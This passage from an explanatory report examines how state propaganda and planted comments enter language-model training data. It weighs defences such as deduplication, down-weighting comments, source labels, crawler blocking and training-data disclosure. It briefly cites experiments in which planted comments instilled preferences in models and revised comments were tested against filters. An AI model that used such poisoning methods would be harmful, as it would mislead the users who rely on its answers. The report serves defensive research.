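The developers also argue that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. That is doubtful for Turkish, since Turkey ranks near the bottom of international press freedom indexes. They applied no comparable topic filter to the corpus's Turkish text, which is about 36 billion tokens.

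Nobody knows whether the filter worked. The developers did not test the model for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They justify filtering partly by citing NewsGuard's disputed audit, which tested chatbots' answers rather than training data.

Training the full model took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, so the developers could not feasibly train a second one for comparison. They could instead train two small models, one with the removed documents and one without, and ask both the same questions in Russian. Researchers tracing Chinese state media did something similar with Llama 2.

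### Filters that don't judge opinions

Blocklists miss text that has spread to other sites, and most of the Chinese state phrasing in the CulturaX corpus had spread this way. Removing duplicates catches more of these copies, and it treats articles from a government and from its critics the same way.

Tilde's developers removed duplicate paragraphs as well as whole documents. Their software treats a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared, and drops the whole document if more than half of it consists of such paragraphs. This would probably catch the Social Design Agency's lightly edited copies of Wikipedia, provided the software processed the originals first. Otherwise, it would remove the originals instead. The method would miss articles that a model had thoroughly reworded, and the developers couldn't use it on the English data because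 there was too much of it.

Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three ways to deal with planted comments. Developers could separate comments from the main text and filter them more strictly, or remove them altogether. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Or they could compare successive crawls of a page and flag it if new comments have appeared.

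Giving comments less weight helps only if there is better text elsewhere. Suppose 900 planted and 100 genuine comments discuss a factory fire, and the developer counts each comment as a tenth of a document:

| | News articles | Planted share at full weight | Planted share at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent press | 100 | 82% | 45% |
| No independent press | 0 | 90% | 90% |

If no newspaper dares to report the fire, residents' comments may be the only genuine account of it, and removing all comments would remove that account too. Comparing crawls could also lead to the removal of genuine comments, because a real disaster produces a sudden burst of comments just as flooding does.

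DFRLab recommends checking archives such as Common Crawl for propaganda before training. It overstates its reason, that only full retraining can remove propaganda a model has learned, since post-training removed most of the planted preferences in Graf's largest model. But prevention is still safer, because later training on true statements did not always repair the damage in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. Small developers rely most on public archives and can least afford to check them. If the archive did the filtering for everyone, each developer would save money, but one mistake or political decision would affect many models.

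### Labels and warnings in answers

A company can stop its chatbot from using a website without retraining the model. This is cheap, but in GDI's small test, excluding 191 sites barely changed the answers. The company must also decide whether users can still request material from blocked sites. According to The Insider, Reporters Without Borders found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reproduced material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions when asked. A historian could have a good reason to ask for this material, but the sanctions may not allow the companies to provide it.

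A label gives readers information without removing anything. A chatbot that cites the Russian news agency TASS, for example, can mention that the Russian government owns it. In the Latvian election audit, chatbots rarely did this. A label also restores some of the information about the source that readers lose when a chatbot rewords a government's article in its own neutral style.

Labels can still be unfair. In 2023 Twitter gave the American public broadcaster NPR the same "state-affiliated" label it had used for Russian and Chinese state media, then changed it after protests. A label is harder to misuse if it states who owns and funds an outlet, and whether the government can dismiss its editors, than if it calls the outlet propaganda.

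Chatbots could also warn users when they find few independent reports. To do this well, they would have to trace reports to their source, because fifty articles that repeat one defence ministry statement count as a single source. Claude did this when asked about the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The drawback is false alarms. If 90% of single-source stories are true, nine out of ten warnings will be about true stories, and users may learn to ignore them.

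### Who lets crawlers in?

News sites increasingly tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, though the major AI crawlers generally obey.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as classified by a rating organisation. The share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10%. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular and may have more staff to manage crawlers, so quality may not explain the whole gap.

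Other counts use different samples. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) covers large British and American sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, covers about 500 publishers. Thunderbit (2026) and Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) come from companies that sell web-scraping tools.

| Source | Sites | Block at least one AI crawler |
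|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news | 60% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Misinformation | 9% |
| Tobitt | Almost 100 top British and American news sites | 79% (training crawlers only) |
| Zyte | Newspapers | 64% |
| IPTC | About 500 publishers | 49% |
| Thunderbit | News sites in a sample of the world's top 10,000 sites | 47% |

Thunderbit also found that 88% of German news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with 80% of French sites and none of the Russian ones. Each country's sample may be small, but the pattern would give Russian outlets an advantage in training data.

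Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites block Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. Suppose reputable sites publish 9,000 articles on a subject and unreliable sites publish 1,000. If blocking removes 45% of the reputable articles and 5% of the unreliable ones from the crawl, the unreliable share rises from 10% to about 16%. That change is noticeable, but much smaller than what a government can achieve by silencing its critics.

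Large AI companies can pay publishers for their articles, and several have done so. Developers who depend on Common Crawl usually can't, so open and low-budget models are harmed most when publishers block crawlers. Blocking affects web search less than training. In IPTC's count, 38% of publishers blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but only 20% blocked its search crawler. Paywalls can still keep a chatbot from reading an article that its search has found, while state media are often free to read.

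Publishers block crawlers because they need to earn money from their work, so asking them to stop is unrealistic. They could instead let crawlers access a few articles, such as fact-checks and election guides, on subjects that propagandists are targeting. Governments or charities could pay for this, preferably through a body that has no say over what the articles conclude.

Someone also has to write the articles. If a reporter costs $300 a day, the same money would buy about 32,000 articles from GPT-5.2 at the prices given earlier. A single well-ranked report can end a data void, so the reporter doesn't need to match that number. But checking whether an army has captured a village takes time, and chatbots may repeat a false claim until the report appears.

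Governments can fill data voids too, and their methods may look just like LLM grooming. The Hanover Institute wrote short answers to likely questions and cited academic papers, which fact-checkers should also do. The important questions are whether the material is accurate and whether readers can see who paid for it.

### Do warnings help readers?

Learning about a flood can make people resist it, much as some of Roberts's Gmail users resisted the slowdown. But a warning can also make people doubt true claims. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong more sceptical of both false and true claims.

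Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how much of what people see is false. Suppose it reduces belief in false stories from 40% to 30%, and in true stories from 70% to 65%. Someone who reads 95 true stories and five false ones will, on average, reject about five more true stories but only 0.5 more false ones. If half of the 100 stories are false, the same reader will on average reject five more false stories and 2.5 more true ones.

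General warnings that the internet is full of fakes may therefore do more harm than good in a country with mostly reliable news, and they could help a campaign that aims to spread doubt. Warnings that name particular sites or accounts seem less likely to damage trust in other sources, although these experiments did not compare the two kinds of warning.

### Who decides what counts as noise?

Removing propaganda by its content requires someone to define propaganda, and even a good filter makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are propaganda, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It removes 90 propaganda documents and 495 genuine ones. The filter is more likely to wrongly flag articles that quote propaganda to refute it, because they contain many of the same words.

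Governments can use the same tools to protect themselves. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, AI developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That includes incitement to subvert state power, a charge the authorities have used against peaceful critics. In practice, both this rule and an EU sanctions list determine which sources a developer leaves out. The EU's list names particular outlets, and RT's French branch was able to challenge its ban in court, though it lost. But a future European government could press to have a newspaper it dislikes added to the list.

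Companies also have this power and can use it without telling anyone. People who ask a chatbot a question can't see what its developers removed from the training data, just as people searching through a flood of information don't notice the report they failed to find.

Developers already discard most of what crawlers collect, so refusing to filter is not a solution. Filters for spam and style also favour some writers over others, even if nobody intended a political effect.

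Developers can limit the danger by relying first on rules that don't depend on the opinions in a text, such as removing duplicates. When they do judge content, they can reduce a source's weight instead of deleting it, publish the list of affected sites and let the owners appeal. They should also keep the removed text so that outsiders can test what difference its removal made. Appeals take staff time, and propagandists can use a published list to see which domains to abandon, though they would probably notice anyway when chatbots stopped citing those domains.

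### Showing what models learned from

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A voluntary code from 2025 explains how to meet the Act's rules on transparency, copyright and safety. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the code and that xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both companies must still obey the Act.

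The European Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a more general description of the datasets, including their sources or owners.

A list of domains might show that a company had collected text from the Pravda network. It would show much less about text that had spread to other sites, as Chinese state phrasing has. It also wouldn't show how much text from each site remained after filtering.

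Full access to the data would reveal far more, and Olmo 3 and CulturaX show that some developers are willing to provide it. But releasing the data exposes companies to copyright claims and helps competitors. Graf and colleagues warn that it also lets attackers study the filters, although in their own test, repeatedly revising comments to get past the filters did not significantly help.

A company could avoid most of these drawbacks by giving independent researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, or by searching its own data for known state media and publishing the totals for each language. Waight's team searched 189 million Chinese documents this way, so a large AI company could do the same.
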